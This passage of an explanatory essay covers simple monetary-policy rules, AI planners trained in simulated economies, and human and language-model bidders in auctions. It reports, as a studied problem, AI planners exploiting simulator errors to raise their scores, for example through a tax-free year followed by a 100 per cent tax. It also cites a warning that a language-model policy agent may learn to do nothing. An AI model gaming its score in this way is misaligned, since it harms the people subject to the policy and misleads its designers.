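| Lowest worst loss across the three | 0.9 | 27% | 10% | 89% |
| Lowest average loss across the three | 0.6 | 26% | 15% | 12% |

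For scale, Levin and Williams calculate that this loss was about 125 per cent higher in the United States in the 1970s than in the 1990s. They would accept an excess of 25 or even 50 per cent, but not one far above 100 per cent.

A ρ above 1 commits the bank to pushing the rate ever further from normal until the economy responds. If people look ahead, the prospect alone changes their spending, and the bank seldom has to go far. In the backward-looking model, people don't look ahead and a rate change takes years to have its full effect, so the bank overshoots in one direction and then the other, in swings that grow without limit.

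The rule for the mixed model and the rule with the lowest worst-case loss have the same coefficients when rounded to one decimal place, but their excess losses in the backward-looking model are 581 and 89 per cent respectively. A central bank that published either rule with rounded coefficients would not know which loss to expect.

The worst-case rule also serves its own purpose poorly. Losses in the mixed model are high under any policy, so minimising the largest loss mostly means choosing the rule that suits that model. This is Hartline's objection to the worst-case guarantee. The average-loss rule does far better when judged by regret. Its largest regret is about 3, in the same units as the loss, compared with about 10 for the worst-case rule.

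Levin and Williams also varied how many numbers the rule contains. When they chose rules by average loss across all three models, increasing the count from three to six left the average excess at 17 per cent. Dropping last quarter's interest rate from the three-number rule, which leaves two numbers as in Taylor's rule, raised the excess to 30 per cent. In this test the protection came from choosing the rule in several models at once, rather than from using fewer numbers.

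The average-loss rule also did tolerably in five models not used to choose it, with excess losses of 5 to 52 per cent. But no simple rule works well across the three original models if the bank cares only about inflation and steady interest rates. In the backward-looking model, interest rates affect inflation only through output, so the bank has to respond strongly to the output gap, while in the other two models it should barely respond to the gap. The best compromise rule has an average excess loss of about 60 per cent.

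### Why robust control did not always help

Robust control is a formal method for guarding against model errors. The designer starts from one reference model, allows for errors within some distance of it, and picks the rule with the best worst case. Onatski and Stock (2000), in *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty in a Small Model*, applied it to Rudebusch and Svensson's backward-looking model. They considered only rules with ρ at zero, which Levin and Williams found to perform poorly when people look ahead. Marc Giannoni applied robust methods to the forward-looking model and found an even higher ρ than the ordinary optimum, which is unstable in the backward-looking model.

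Both exercises protect the bank if the economy is close to one model, but not if the other model is correct. This is because, as Thomas Sargent had anticipated, the unusual disturbances a designer allows for still pass through the reference model's equations, so preparing for worse disturbances doesn't help if those equations are wrong.

Giannoni based the size of the possible errors on the standard errors of estimated parameters, which measure sampling error. Levin and Williams conclude that this kind of uncertainty is small compared with uncertainty about which model to use. Onatski and Williams (2003), in *Modeling Model Uncertainty*, warn that different assumptions about uncertainty can lead to drastically different "robust" policies.

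### When the bank misjudges capacity

Levin and Williams assume that the central bank measures the output gap correctly. Levin and colleagues allow for data that arrive a quarter late and find that the delay does little harm, but they do not allow for errors in the data.

Suppose output is at capacity, but the bank believes that it is 2 per cent below. In the long run, in any model where monetary policy cannot hold output above capacity for ever, the interest rate must equal r* plus inflation. Under Taylor's rule, that requires

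0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × (−2) = 0

so inflation settles at 4 per cent, twice the target. Under the first-difference rule in the earlier table, the condition is 0.8 × (inflation − 2) − 2 = 0, and inflation settles at 4.5 per cent. Leaving out r* protects the bank from errors about r*, but the error about capacity does slightly more damage.

Isard, Laxton and Eliasson (1999), in *Simple Monetary Policy Rules Under Model Uncertainty*, tested rules in a moderately nonlinear model in which the lowest unemployment rate compatible with stable inflation drifts over time. Conventional Taylor rules performed very poorly, and so did rules with a high ρ, particularly when policymakers' errors about that unemployment rate persisted from one period to the next. Isard and colleagues object to testing rules only in linear models because such models understate the consequences of reacting too late to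 an overheating economy. Levin and his co-authors used only models that are linear or close to it.

Taylor and Williams nevertheless conclude from their review that simple rules are often more robust than fully optimal ones, and that economies did better when central banks acted roughly as such rules prescribe. They are not neutral, since Taylor devised the best-known rule and Williams co-wrote both cross-model tests above. The historical evidence is also weak, because smaller shocks may explain why economies did better in those periods. The cross-model tests support the narrower claim that a simple rule chosen with several models in mind performs nearly as well in each model as the best rule for that model.

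### Brainard's case for caution

In 1967 William Brainard described a kind of protection that has nothing to do with simplicity. Suppose a central bank wants to lower inflation by 2 points. A policy step of size x lowers it by k × x, where k averages 1 but has a standard deviation of 0.5. The average squared miss is

(2 − x)² + 0.25x²

The term 0.25x² appears because a larger step magnifies the effect of uncertainty about k. Setting the derivative to zero gives 2.5x = 4, so x = 1.6, which is 80% of the full step. The average squared miss is then 0.8, compared with 1 for the full step. In general, if k has mean m and standard deviation s, the best step is m/(m² + s²) times the desired change.

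The cautious rule has one number, like the full-response rule, and is equally easy to read. It does better on average because it avoids large overshoots. If k turns out to be 1.5, the cautious bank misses by 0.4 points instead of 1, while if k is 0.5, it misses by 1.2 points instead of 1.

Caution helps only if the bank knows roughly how uncertain it is. A bank that wrongly believes s is zero takes the full step. A bank can also be too cautious. Multiplying Taylor's response of 1.5 points per point of inflation by 0.8 leaves 1.2, but multiplying it by 0.6 leaves 0.9, which is too little to control inflation in most models.

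Brainard studied one model with an uncertain parameter, but a similar result holds across models. In *Monetary policy rules*, Dueck and Verona compared 29 models of the United States and nine of the euro area. The rule that did best across all the models responded much less to inflation and output growth than the average of the rules that did best in each model.

### Learning systems as central bankers

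Researchers have begun to train interest-rate rules by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries interest rates in a simulated economy and adjusts its rule according to the resulting scores. Hinterlang and Tänzer (2021), in *Optimal monetary policy using reinforcement learning*, trained rules in two simulated economies based on US data from 1987 to 2007, one linear and the other a neural network. In the linear economy, their best rule had a loss of 1.80, compared with 1.96 for Taylor's rule. In the neural-network economy, linear rules cut the loss by over 35 per cent and nonlinear rules, which are themselves neural networks, by over 43 per cent.

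The larger gains come from an unusual economy in which higher interest rates *raise* inflation when output is below capacity. Hinterlang and Tänzer suggest this may reflect the particular period in the data. It is part of the reason Taylor's rule does badly there. One of their nonlinear rules also behaves oddly. When inflation is above target, it sets a lower interest rate if output is above capacity than if output is at capacity. They suspect that this combination rarely or never came up in the program's training.

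Hinterlang and Tänzer then ran the linear rules in 11 other models. Although the rules had been trained in one economy, they generally kept inflation and output steadier in the others than the standard simple rules did. Versions that also respond to the previous quarter's inflation and output, with five parameters instead of three, did better still. Hinterlang and Tänzer did not test the nonlinear rules in the other models, so their results don't show whether the extra gain from complexity would survive a change of model.

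Most of the more recent results come from testing a system in the same simulator that trained it. In *Teaching an Artificial Central Bank to Conduct Monetary Policy*, Flak (2025) reports that a trained program had losses 10 to 50 per cent below those of standard Taylor rules in a nonlinear simulated economy where people do not have rational expectations. In a purely linear version of the economy, the program learned a variant of Taylor's rule by itself.

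Wang, Feinstein and Chen (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Monetary Policy Under Macroeconomic Uncertainty*, compared nine learning methods in a linear model estimated from US data. One of the oldest and simplest methods did best, with an average score of −615. A deep neural network scored −681, Taylor's rule −683, and never changing the interest rate −715. Wang and colleagues suggest that simpler approaches may be more robust. The best method is simple, but the rule it produces is a table of 1,512 economic situations with an instruction for each, far longer than Taylor's formula. They also note that they trained and tested every method in the same model, and the difference between the top two is negligible by their own measure.

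In *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026) design a test closer to the one Levin and colleagues ran. They place a small language model in six economic simulators, where it reads the state of the economy and chooses a policy action each turn. They plan to compare the trained model with simple linear rules in simulators it has not seen, but have not yet reported its performance.

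Dubey and colleagues ran preliminary checks with actions chosen by hand and found a problem with the score. In a simulated recession, a small interest-rate cut raised the short-run loss from 216 to 219, and a cut ten times as large raised it to 248. They warn that a language model may learn to do nothing when the harm from acting is immediate and the benefits come several quarters later.

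## AI planners trained on simulated populations

The models that economists use to test interest-rate rules describe the response of the public as a whole with a set of equations. A newer kind of simulator represents people individually, each as a program that learns which actions benefit it under the rule it faces. An AI planner learns alongside them by changing the rule and keeping the changes that raise its score. Researchers call this two-level learning.

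### How two-level learning works

Suppose the planner sets income tax rates. Training repeats four steps:

1. The planner announces the rates.
2. Each simulated person tries different amounts and kinds of work, and does more of whatever leaves her better off after tax.
3. The planner scores the result, for example by total income or by how equally people share it.
4. The planner shifts the rates towards those that scored well, and the simulated people start adapting again.

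If the planner changes tax rates too early, its score partly reflects habits that the simulated workers learned under the old rates. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) therefore trained the workers without any tax at first, then gradually raised the highest rate the planner could set from 10 to 100 per cent.

The simulated people respond to each new rule, so the method avoids the mistake of assuming that old behaviour will continue. But they can adapt only within limits that programmers set, including what they want, what they know and which actions they can take. If any of these is wrong, the simulated people will learn the wrong response. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in a second paper called *The AI Economist*, therefore go too far when they conclude that the method "does not suffer from the Lucas critique".

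### How a planner exploits an error

Suppose a town taxes income for two years. With no tax, people would report $100 million of income a year, and each percentage point of tax lowers that year's figure by $1 million. Revenue is highest with a rate of 50 per cent in both years, which raises $25 million a year, or $50 million in total.

The town's simulator contains one mistake. The simulated people choose their working hours at the start of the first year, on the assumption that the first year's rate will last, and they cannot change them later. If the town has always kept its rate the same from year to year, the simulator matches the town's records perfectly. But the planner can set the two rates separately:

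| Rate in year one | Rate in year two | Revenue in the simulator | Revenue from real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | $50 million | $50 million |
| 50% | 60% | $55 million | $49 million |
| 50% | 100% | $75 million | $25 million |
| 25% | 100% | $94 million | $19 million |
| 0% | 100% | $100 million | 0 |

Each change raises the planner's score but lowers the tax the town would really collect. The final plan draws people into work with a tax-free first year, then taxes all their earnings in the second. Training the simulated people for longer doesn't help, because they can't choose to work less in the second year.

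If the planner has to charge the same rate in both years, it chooses 50 per cent and the town collects the full $50 million. The model gap, the largest difference between simulated and true results, is zero for same-rate rules and $100 million if the two rates can differ.

The protection comes from keeping the rates equal. A rule class with no tax in the first year and any rate in the second also has only one adjustable number, but the planner would set it to 100 per cent and the town would collect nothing. Equal rates would not help if the simulator understated how strongly people respond to tax in both years.

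### The AI Economist

Zheng and colleagues built their 2020 system at the software company Salesforce and tested it in a game with four simulated workers, who collect wood and stone, trade them, and build houses. The most skilled worker earns 22.2 coins per house and the least skilled earns 11.3. At the start of each of ten tax years, the planner sets seven tax rates, one for each bracket of the 2018 US federal income tax, and the revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares. The planner's score is total income multiplied by a measure of equality that ranges from 0 to 1.

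Each worker faces a short list of tax rates chosen by a neural network. The network takes in every worker's position, income and belongings, and it can change the rates every year. The rule that produces the rates is therefore hard to read, even though the rates themselves are easy to read.

In the simulator, the planner scored 16 per cent higher than Saez's formula, which sets rates from an estimated elasticity. The planner raised equality by 47 per cent and lowered total income by 11 per cent compared with no tax. The simulated workers learned to avoid tax by alternating between years of high and low income, which nobody had programmed them to do, but the planner kept its lead over the formula.

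The 2021 paper helps explain why the formula did worse. In a simple economy where each worker makes one decision and nobody affects anyone else, the planner and the formula arrived at almost the same taxes. In the full game, the planner's lead was 12 per cent with four workers and 8.6 per cent with ten. An ordinary regression on the simulated incomes gave an elasticity of about 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value of about 3. (For a flat tax that maximises revenue, those values would mean rates of 53 and 25 per cent.)

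Zheng and colleagues attribute much of this mismatch to trade. When the planner raised a rate that only the most skilled worker paid, that worker bought less wood and stone, and the incomes of the poorer workers who sold them fell. The short formula misses this effect because it treats workers as independent, so in this case it had the wrong model. The flexible planner was bound to have the right one, because the same simulator trained and scored it.

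Zheng and colleagues also tried a tax schedule on human participants in 2020, recruiting Americans online to play for real money. The schedule did about as well as Saez's formula on the combined measure of income and equality. In 51 rounds with 58 participants, only its advantage over no tax was statistically significant. In a second batch of 60 rounds, the schedule beat Saez's formula, the US federal rates and no tax on a measure that gives more weight to poorer players.

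The experiment did not test whether the 16 per cent gain would hold with real people. The participants faced one fixed schedule, not the planner that changed its rates every year. Even in the simulator, that schedule had been only about as good as Saez's formula.

The game people played also differed from the simulation. Zheng and colleagues removed trading because they could not make it easy enough to use, and trade was one of the ways the planner had outperformed the formula. They divided the bracket income limits by three because people produced less than the simulated workers. Some participants blocked others from reaching wood and stone, which the simulated workers had not learned to do. The results show that a schedule from a simulator can work tolerably well with people in a similar game, after some adjustment.

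Zheng and colleagues report in a footnote that they also tried linear planners, which set taxes from a weighted sum of what they observe. These planners did significantly worse in the simulator than the other taxes, so the researchers left them out of the human experiment. This is evidence that restricting the planner worsens its performance, but it doesn't show whether a linear planner would have lost less performance when real people replaced the simulated ones. Zheng and colleagues also found that planners whose choices were more random transferred less well to people.

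### A pandemic planner with readable rules

In *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021) restricted their planner from the start. They simulated the Covid-19 pandemic in the United States, with the federal government as the planner and 51 local governments (the states and Washington, D.C.). The federal government chooses how much money to pay people, up to about $55 per person per day. Each local government adapts to these payments and chooses one of ten levels of restrictions.

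To keep the rules simple and easy to explain, Trott and colleagues used log-linear rules at both levels. The probability that state i chooses level j is

exp(b_ij + the sum over k of W_kj × o_k) ÷ Z

Here o_k is the k-th thing the state observes, such as infections or vaccinations, and W_kj is its weight for level j. The number b_ij measures state i's general leaning towards level j, and Z makes the ten probabilities add up to 1. If the weight on infections is 2 higher for level 8 than for level 3, each extra unit of infections multiplies the odds of level 8 over level 3 by e², or about 7.4.

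All the states share the same weights, so anyone can look up how the rule responds to infections. But the rule still has many adjustable numbers, with 51 × 10 = 510 for the leanings alone. Trott and colleagues also limited policy changes to once every 28 days for restrictions and once every 90 days for federal payments.

In the simulator, the learned rules raised the federal government's welfare score by 4.7 per cent compared with the policies that governments actually followed. Welfare rose in 33 of the 51 local jurisdictions. The rules imposed stricter measures early on and relaxed them sooner, which led to considerably fewer deaths but higher average unemployment. Federal payments averaged $35 billion, compared with $630 billion in reality.

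That comparison favours the learned rules because Trott and colleagues trained them in a simulator fitted to data from 2020, which no government had in March 2020. The low payments also depend on how much weight the federal government gives health relative to the economy. When the researchers quadrupled that weight, the planner paid out $4.4 trillion.

To test robustness, Trott and colleagues altered two parameters without retraining the rules. They multiplied the effect of restrictions on the spread of the virus by values between 0.85 and 1.15, and their effect on unemployment by values between 0.5 and 1.5. The learned rules still beat past policy for most combinations of these values, but not where the changes were strong.

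The grid covers errors in the strength of two effects, but every version of the simulator has the same structure. Infections never cross state lines, the public never tires of restrictions, and there is only one variant of the virus. The comparison also favors the learned rules, because they react to the altered infections and unemployment, while past policy is a fixed list of decisions. A complicated rule that reacts to conditions would have the same advantage.

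Despite their simple form, the rules fitted a peculiarity of the simulator, but their readable weights made the problem easy to find. As time passed, the rules shifted strongly towards looser restrictions, whatever the state of the pandemic. Every training run started on 22 March 2020, and vaccines always arrived in January 2021, so the date was a reliable guide in the simulator. In a real pandemic, vaccines might come late, and a rule that relied on the date could relax restrictions too soon. Trott and colleagues suggest that a practitioner could reduce or remove the rules' reliance on elapsed time.

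Trott and colleagues suggest that simple policies may be more robust, but they compare their log-linear rules only with past policy. They report no results for a less restricted planner, such as a neural network, in the same simulator. The study therefore does not isolate the effect of simplicity. A more flexible rule might have produced a gain larger or smaller than 4.7 per cent, and better or worse results on the grid.

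### Simulated people based on real ones

The workers in the AI Economist pursue a goal that programmers wrote for them, but simulated people can also be trained to imitate real ones. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster and colleagues had people play an investment game where they could keep their money or put it into a common fund. They trained simulated players to imitate these people, and a planner learned to share out the fund in a way that would win the players' votes. When new groups of people played, a majority preferred the planner's rule to one that humans had designed. This tests the whole process on people, from the data to the final rule, but it is much easier to replay a short game with new participants than to try out a national tax.

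Language models are a cheaper way to simulate people. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) gave each of 100 simulated workers a short biography based on US census data, and a language model chose how many hours each worked. The planner, also a language model, proposed changes to seven tax rates after reading the scores of earlier rates.

The planner's rates raised welfare by 93 per cent compared with US federal rates. A search that started from these rates and varied them raised it by 114 per cent. In a second economy with three tax brackets and simpler preferences, Saez's formula also beat the planner. The paper's abstract nevertheless reports an improvement over Saez's approach.

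The 93 per cent gain depends partly on how the simulation treats opinions. The language model classifies each worker as satisfied or dissatisfied with the taxes, and dissatisfied workers lose welfare. Karten and colleagues set the penalty so that a mismatch in a single bracket halves a worker's welfare. The planner can therefore raise its score by satisfying simulated entrepreneurs and teachers, whether or not real ones would be satisfied.

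Karten and colleagues set the simulated workers' skills to match the US income distribution closely, so the match is no evidence that the workers would change their hours as Americans would. Adding more workers would not solve this problem, because the same small language model simulates all 100 of them, and an error in how it responds to tax could affect every worker in the same direction.

In *PolicySim*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained language models on the actions of real users of the social networks X and Weibo. The models learned to imitate these actions and to prefer them to alternatives that an untrained model produced. A planner then adjusts what the simulated network shows its users, for example to encourage contact between people who disagree. Huang and colleagues report that the simulation is accurate for individual users and for the network as a whole.

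The training data, however, come from networks that already had their own systems for recommending posts. A model can reproduce what people did under those systems and still be wrong about how they would respond to a new one, just as the forecasters Lucas criticised could predict well without being able to compare policies. Realistic biographies and accurate imitation of past posts can't rule out this error, so researchers would need to give people and a language-model population the same unfamiliar rule and compare how much each group changes its behaviour.

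### Repairing the simulator

A designer can try to make the simulator harder to exploit, rather than restrict the rules. One method is to vary the simulator during training so that a rule has to work in many versions of it.

Suppose the town trains its planner half the time in the faulty simulator and half the time in one where people can change their hours in the second year. The rates with the best average score are about 29 and 86 per cent, and with them the town actually collects about $33 million instead of nothing. If the planner instead maximises the worse of the two scores, it sets both rates at 50 per cent and the town collects $50 million.

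Either way, somebody has to suspect the mistake before training starts. If versions of the town differed only in how strongly people respond to tax, they would all still contain the mistake. Central-bank researchers who choose a rule using several rival models have the same problem with any assumption all the models share.

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, propose a way to search for such mistakes. They point out that a simulator can be 99 per cent accurate on average and still fail at one crucial step, which a planner can learn to visit again and again. Their method, developed at Google Research, is a game between two players. One looks for the rule r whose simulated value W(r) is furthest from its true value V(r), and the other changes the simulator to make that difference as small as possible:

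minimise, over simulators, the maximum over r of |V(r) − W(r)|

The maximum is the model gap from the loss inequality. A designer who restricts the rule class tries to shrink this gap by removing rules, while Dann and colleagues shrink it by correcting the simulator. They prove that finding the worst rule can be treated as an ordinary learning problem, in which a program earns a reward wherever the simulator predicts badly.

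In tests on control tasks, Dann and colleagues reduced prediction errors by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the situations that mattered most. Policies trained only in the corrected simulator did nearly as well as possible in the real environment.

The method needs real outcomes for the rules that the simulator gets wrong, and these are harder to collect in an economy than in these tasks, where an engineer can let a machine fail a few times. In the town, the search would lead straight to a tax-free year followed by a 100 per cent tax, which the town could hardly try on its residents.

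### Experiments in the real system

Many designers update their simulators with new data while a rule is in use. *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, shows why this may not be enough. If a shop orders ten items a day and always sells out, its records show that it can sell ten, but not whether it could sell fifteen. If demand rises, the records stay the same, and a simulator fitted to them keeps recommending ten.

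Parikh and colleagues construct a case in which the loss grows with the square of time. Suppose the shop's usual order earns $100 a day. A different order would earn $90 at first, plus $1 for each day the shop has stuck to its usual order. After ten days the two are equally good, but the shop never sees this in its records.

Over 110 days, the best plan is to switch after 60 days, when the other order earns $150 a day. This brings in an extra $50 a day for 50 days, or $2,500. Over 210 days, the best plan is to switch after 110 days, and the shop misses out on $10,000 if it never switches. Updating the simulator more often makes no difference, because the data contain nothing about the other order.

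New data can be enough if they reveal a common cause. For example, if the shop knows how each level of demand affects sales of every product, it may be able to tell from sales of the products it stocks that demand has risen. Otherwise the shop has to try a different order. Parikh and colleagues recommend doing this at random in a sample of places for a limited time, with a cap on the cost that the simulator predicts.

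They compared several approaches in a simulated fleet of 999 vending machines:

- When stocking mistakes were cheap, no approach improved much on leaving the original policy alone. The gains were about 3 per cent at most.
- When mistakes were expensive and demand shifted at many machines without showing up in the records, limited experiments typically raised the value of the operation by 72 per cent. Updating the simulator from ordinary records raised it by 51 per cent.
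- When mistakes were expensive but nothing had changed, the experiments usually cost about 2 per cent. Two methods that explored on all machines without a cap on costs lost between 16 and 96 per cent.

Parikh and colleagues used no real sales data, so even the "real system" in this comparison was a simulation. They also proved that experimenting with a worse action unavoidably causes some loss if nothing has changed, and that a tighter limit on this loss lowers the chance of detecting a change that has happened.

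Taxes are harder to experiment on than vending machines. Parikh and colleagues assume that what happens at one machine does not affect the others, but in the AI Economist a tax on one worker changed the incomes of the rest. A trial on a few hundred taxpayers would miss most of these effects. People may also respond differently to a tax they know will end soon, as firms do with Lucas's temporary tax credit. A designer can use a trial to correct some of the simulator's errors, but may have to wait years to discover others.

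### What restricting the rules adds

Restricting the rule class is a form of regularisation, which means limiting how closely an optimiser can fit its data or its model. Pseudo-dimension measures how much this helps against sampling error, but no comparable measure predicts how much it will help against a misspecified simulator.

Restriction still has an advantage over the other defences, because it needs no new data and can block an error that nobody has thought of. The town could have required equal rates because its records covered nothing else, even if it did not know what was wrong with the simulator. Varying the simulator works only if the designer includes the right kind of variation, and the Google and Amazon methods both need results from rules or actions outside current practice.

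Keeping the planner close to rules that people have already lived under leaves the simulator's errors in place, so the planner may still choose a bad rule. It can also rule out the best response to a real change, as when a shop that keeps to its usual order sizes never tries the larger order that a real rise in demand calls for. Experiments seem the better defence where small trials are cheap and people in the trial do not affect those outside it. Where trials are slow or dangerous, there is a stronger case for staying close to familiar rules because, by the Lucas critique, people's behaviour may change under new ones.

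Neither the AI Economist nor the pandemic study ran the experiment that would measure the value of simplicity itself. In that experiment, researchers would train simple and flexible rules in the same simulator, with the same goal and the same amount of tuning, then score both without retraining, either in a second simulator with different assumptions about behaviour or on people. In 2020, Zheng and colleagues had linear planners, neural-network planners and paid participants, which is most of what the experiment needs, but they did not test the linear planners on people. A similar comparison is missing in central banking, where Hinterlang and Tänzer tested only their linear rules in other models.

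The flexible rules will usually score higher in the simulator that trained them. Simple rules do better only if the flexible rules lose more than that lead when the simulator changes. Researchers would also need to repeat the test with several kinds of simulator error, including missing actions, wrong goals, and responses that are too strong or too weak, because a restriction that protects against one may not protect against another. Testing equally short but arbitrary rules, like the town's tax-free first year, would help separate the effect of having few numbers from the effect of choosing the right restriction.

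## Experiments on whether people and AI agents play simple mechanisms correctly

The seller in a second-price auction doesn't need to model bidders' beliefs, but only if bidders bid what the item is worth to them. If they don't, the seller needs a model of their mistakes, and that model can be wrong too. Economists have therefore tested whether people find the best strategy in simple mechanisms, and more recently whether language models do.

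### Sealed bids and clocks in the laboratory

In a typical experiment, each participant learns what a prize is worth to her, say $62, and earns the difference between that value and the price if she wins. The experimenter sets the value, so in a second-price auction any bid other than $62 is a measurable mistake. John Kagel and Dan Levin reported in 1993 that people tend to bid above their values in sealed-bid second-price auctions, and the same pattern appears in many other experiments.

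These bidders get little warning from experience, because someone who bids $70 for the $62 prize loses money only if the highest rival bid falls between $62 and $70. Otherwise, she gets the same result as if she had bid truthfully.

Li's 2017 paper on obvious strategy-proofness included an experiment with 144 participants in groups of four at Ohio State University. Half the groups played ten sealed second-price auctions, and the other half played ten ascending clock auctions. The instructions gave no advice on how to bid. Each group then played ten rounds of an unfamiliar variant, in which the winner had to beat the second-highest bid by a random amount of up to $3 and paid that bid plus the random amount.

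In the last task, players each received one of four cash prizes, in an order set by a random priority score. Some groups ranked the prizes in advance, while others picked from the remaining prizes when their turn came. A player does best by ranking the prizes from most to least valuable in the first version and by picking the most valuable remaining prize in the second.

| Task | Sealed bid or list | Clock or live choice |
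|---|---|---|
| Standard auction, average price error in rounds 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Standard auction, average price error in rounds 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Unfamiliar auction, average price error in rounds 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| Unfamiliar auction, average price error in rounds 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |
| Cash prizes, games with the wrong outcome | 36% | 7% |

The price error is the gap between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value. If everyone bid truthfully, the winner of a standard auction would gain about $4 on average. The early errors in sealed auctions were twice that amount.

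The mistakes with cash prizes are more surprising, because players knew what every prize was worth and only had to rank them. Of their lists, 29 per cent contained an error, most often a swap of the top two prizes. The largest prize was only $1.25, so Li repeated the task with prizes of up to $15 and 404 new participants, who each played once. The larger prizes did not noticeably improve the lists. With lists, 40 per cent of games had the wrong outcome, compared with 8 per cent when players chose live.

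### Which part of the clock helps

In Li's clock auction, unlike a sealed-bid auction, bidders watch the price rise, decide live whether to stay in, and see how many rivals remain. Only the live decision is needed to make truthful bidding obviously dominant.

Yves Breitmoser and Sebastian Schweighofer-Kodritsch separated these features in an experiment published in 2022. They recruited about 340 participants in Berlin, reused Li's instructions and random values, and added three new formats. In two of them, bidders submitted sealed bids and then watched a clock carry the bids out, with each bidder leaving automatically at the price she had written down. Some formats also hid the number of remaining rivals. After the first three rounds, the total improvement from the sealed auction to Li's clock broke down as follows:

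| Change | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|
| Replaying sealed bids on a clock | about 50% |
| Letting bidders decide live | 12%, not statistically significant |
| Showing how many rivals remain during live bidding | almost 40% |

The feature that matters in the theory therefore had the smallest effect. Seeing rivals drop out accounted for almost 40 per cent, although it should not matter, because a bidder learns nothing about her own value from a rival's exit. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch suspect that bidders understand the auction better after seeing somebody drop out at a price close to their own value, but they formed this idea after seeing the data.

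The replay helped by changing what people learned. Those who never saw a clock learned to overbid, and eventually about 40 per cent of their bids were more than €1 above their value. That share stayed below 20 per cent in all the other formats. An online marketplace that cannot bring its bidders together at the same time could replay their sealed bids and perhaps get much of the benefit of a live clock.

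A replay cannot help people who take part only once. In the first round, average errors were €6 to €10 with live clocks and €12 to €15 in the sealed-bid formats. Familiarity with rising prices seems to explain this difference better than live decisions do, because live bidding brought no advantage in the unfamiliar variant, even at the start.

Obvious strategy-proofness also failed to help in an experiment on rationing, where a mechanism with this property performed no better than asking people directly what they wanted. The definition is a useful guide to which mechanisms people will find easy, but a designer still has to test each one.

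### Misreporting in the residency match

American medical graduates have much more at stake than laboratory participants, and they get far more help. The clearinghouse that assigns them to their first jobs has used forms of deferred acceptance since the early 1950s, at first with hospitals making the offers and since 1998 with students applying to hospitals. On its website, it tells students to rank jobs honestly and offers tutorials on the algorithm. Some special features make the mechanism not quite strategy-proof, but in simulations of five years of matches, at most nine of the more than 20,000 applicants each year could have gained by lying.

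Rees-Jones (2016), in *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, surveyed 579 students from 23 medical schools after they submitted their rankings but before they knew the results. About 17 per cent said that their list did not match their true preferences. Only 5 per cent said they had done this strategically, which is the clearest sign of a misunderstanding. Another 11 per cent gave other reasons, often a partner's needs or a preferred location. Some may have ranked jobs truthfully but taken "preferences" to mean only professional ones.

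Students who have repeatedly been told to be honest may not want to admit that they weren't, so the true figure could be higher. Rees-Jones checked the answers against students' predictions of how happy they would be in each job. The predictions matched the submitted rankings less well for students who said they had not been truthful, which suggests that the answers were informative. Students with better grades and test scores were less likely to report strategic lying.

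In a later online experiment, 1,714 medical students did a paid matching task just after taking part in the real match. This time researchers could compare each student's ranking with the best one, and they found that 23 per cent of students misrepresented their preferences.

Many such mistakes do no harm. In Israel's match for postgraduate psychology programmes, some applicants ranked a place without funding above the same place with funding. Artemov, Che and He (2018) cite a finding that 19 per cent of applicants there made clear mistakes. In their own study of one type of mistake, they found that 80 to 98 per cent of the mistakes did not change what the applicant received. For example, an applicant with no chance of a funded place loses nothing by ranking it too low.

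Mistakes that are harmless to applicants may still cause problems for the designer. A strategy-proof match is attractive partly because officials can learn what people want from the lists, and use this to plan new places or compare possible reforms. If applicants leave out or demote options they think are out of reach, the lists understate demand for those options, and collecting more lists would not remove this bias.

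### Advice and explanations

Rees-Jones describes an experiment by Pablo Guillen and Rustamdjan Hakimov in which advice on what to do was much more effective than a detailed explanation of the mechanism at getting people to report their preferences truthfully. Some participants received only the advice, and others received the explanation. The mechanism was top trading cycles, which is strategy-proof and in effect lets students trade their priority at one school for a place at another.

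This weakens one argument for rules that the public can read. Participants may play well because they trust a recommendation, even if they cannot follow its reasoning. They then depend on the advice being right, and both the medical clearinghouse and Google have wrongly told participants that honesty was their best strategy. Advice from other participants can be unreliable too. In an experiment by Tingting Ding and Andrew Schotter, participants advised those who came after them, and truth-telling declined over time.

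A readable rule is still useful here because experts can check whether the official advice is true, but only a few people need to understand the rule for that.

### Language models as bidders

People and firms can now delegate bids to AI agents, which may not make the same mistakes as people. Zhu and colleagues ran auctions with three bidders, whose values were whole numbers of dollars between 0 and 49. They used older models from 2024 and early 2025, which could follow the task but still made enough errors to study. The table shows how far the average bid was from the bidder's value:

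| Model | Sealed second-price auction | Ascending clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

All four models did better with the clock, even though it did not show when rivals dropped out. Their improvement therefore cannot come from that information, which helped the participants in Berlin. Some sealed bids were $10 or $20 away from the bidder's value, and these large errors mostly disappeared with the clock.

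The models underbid, whereas people usually overbid. Each model wrote a short plan before bidding, and the most common plan was to bid slightly below value to keep a profit. That makes sense in a first-price auction, where the winner pays her own bid, but not in a second-price auction. GPT-4o hardly changed its approach when the payment rule changed, planning to bid below its value in 66 per cent of first-price, 68 per cent of second-price and 60 per cent of third-price cases.

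Zhu and colleagues also tested an obviously strategy-proof form of deferred acceptance, which exists when schools' priorities are similar enough. Each agent answered questions about whether a particular school was its favourite among those left, instead of submitting a full ranking. The prompt listed the agent's preferences in order, so the agent could read the answer from the list. GPT-4o and Gemini made no mistakes and Gemma made three in 210 decisions, but Claude made 16 in 194, or 8.2 per cent. In 13 of those 16, it turned down its favourite school.

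### Explaining a rule to a language model

Changing the text of the instructions can also help, without any change to the auction. Zhu and colleagues tested twenty changes to the wording, including these:

| Text added to the instructions | Average size of error before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A bid decides whether you win, not what you pay | $3.20 | $1.95 |
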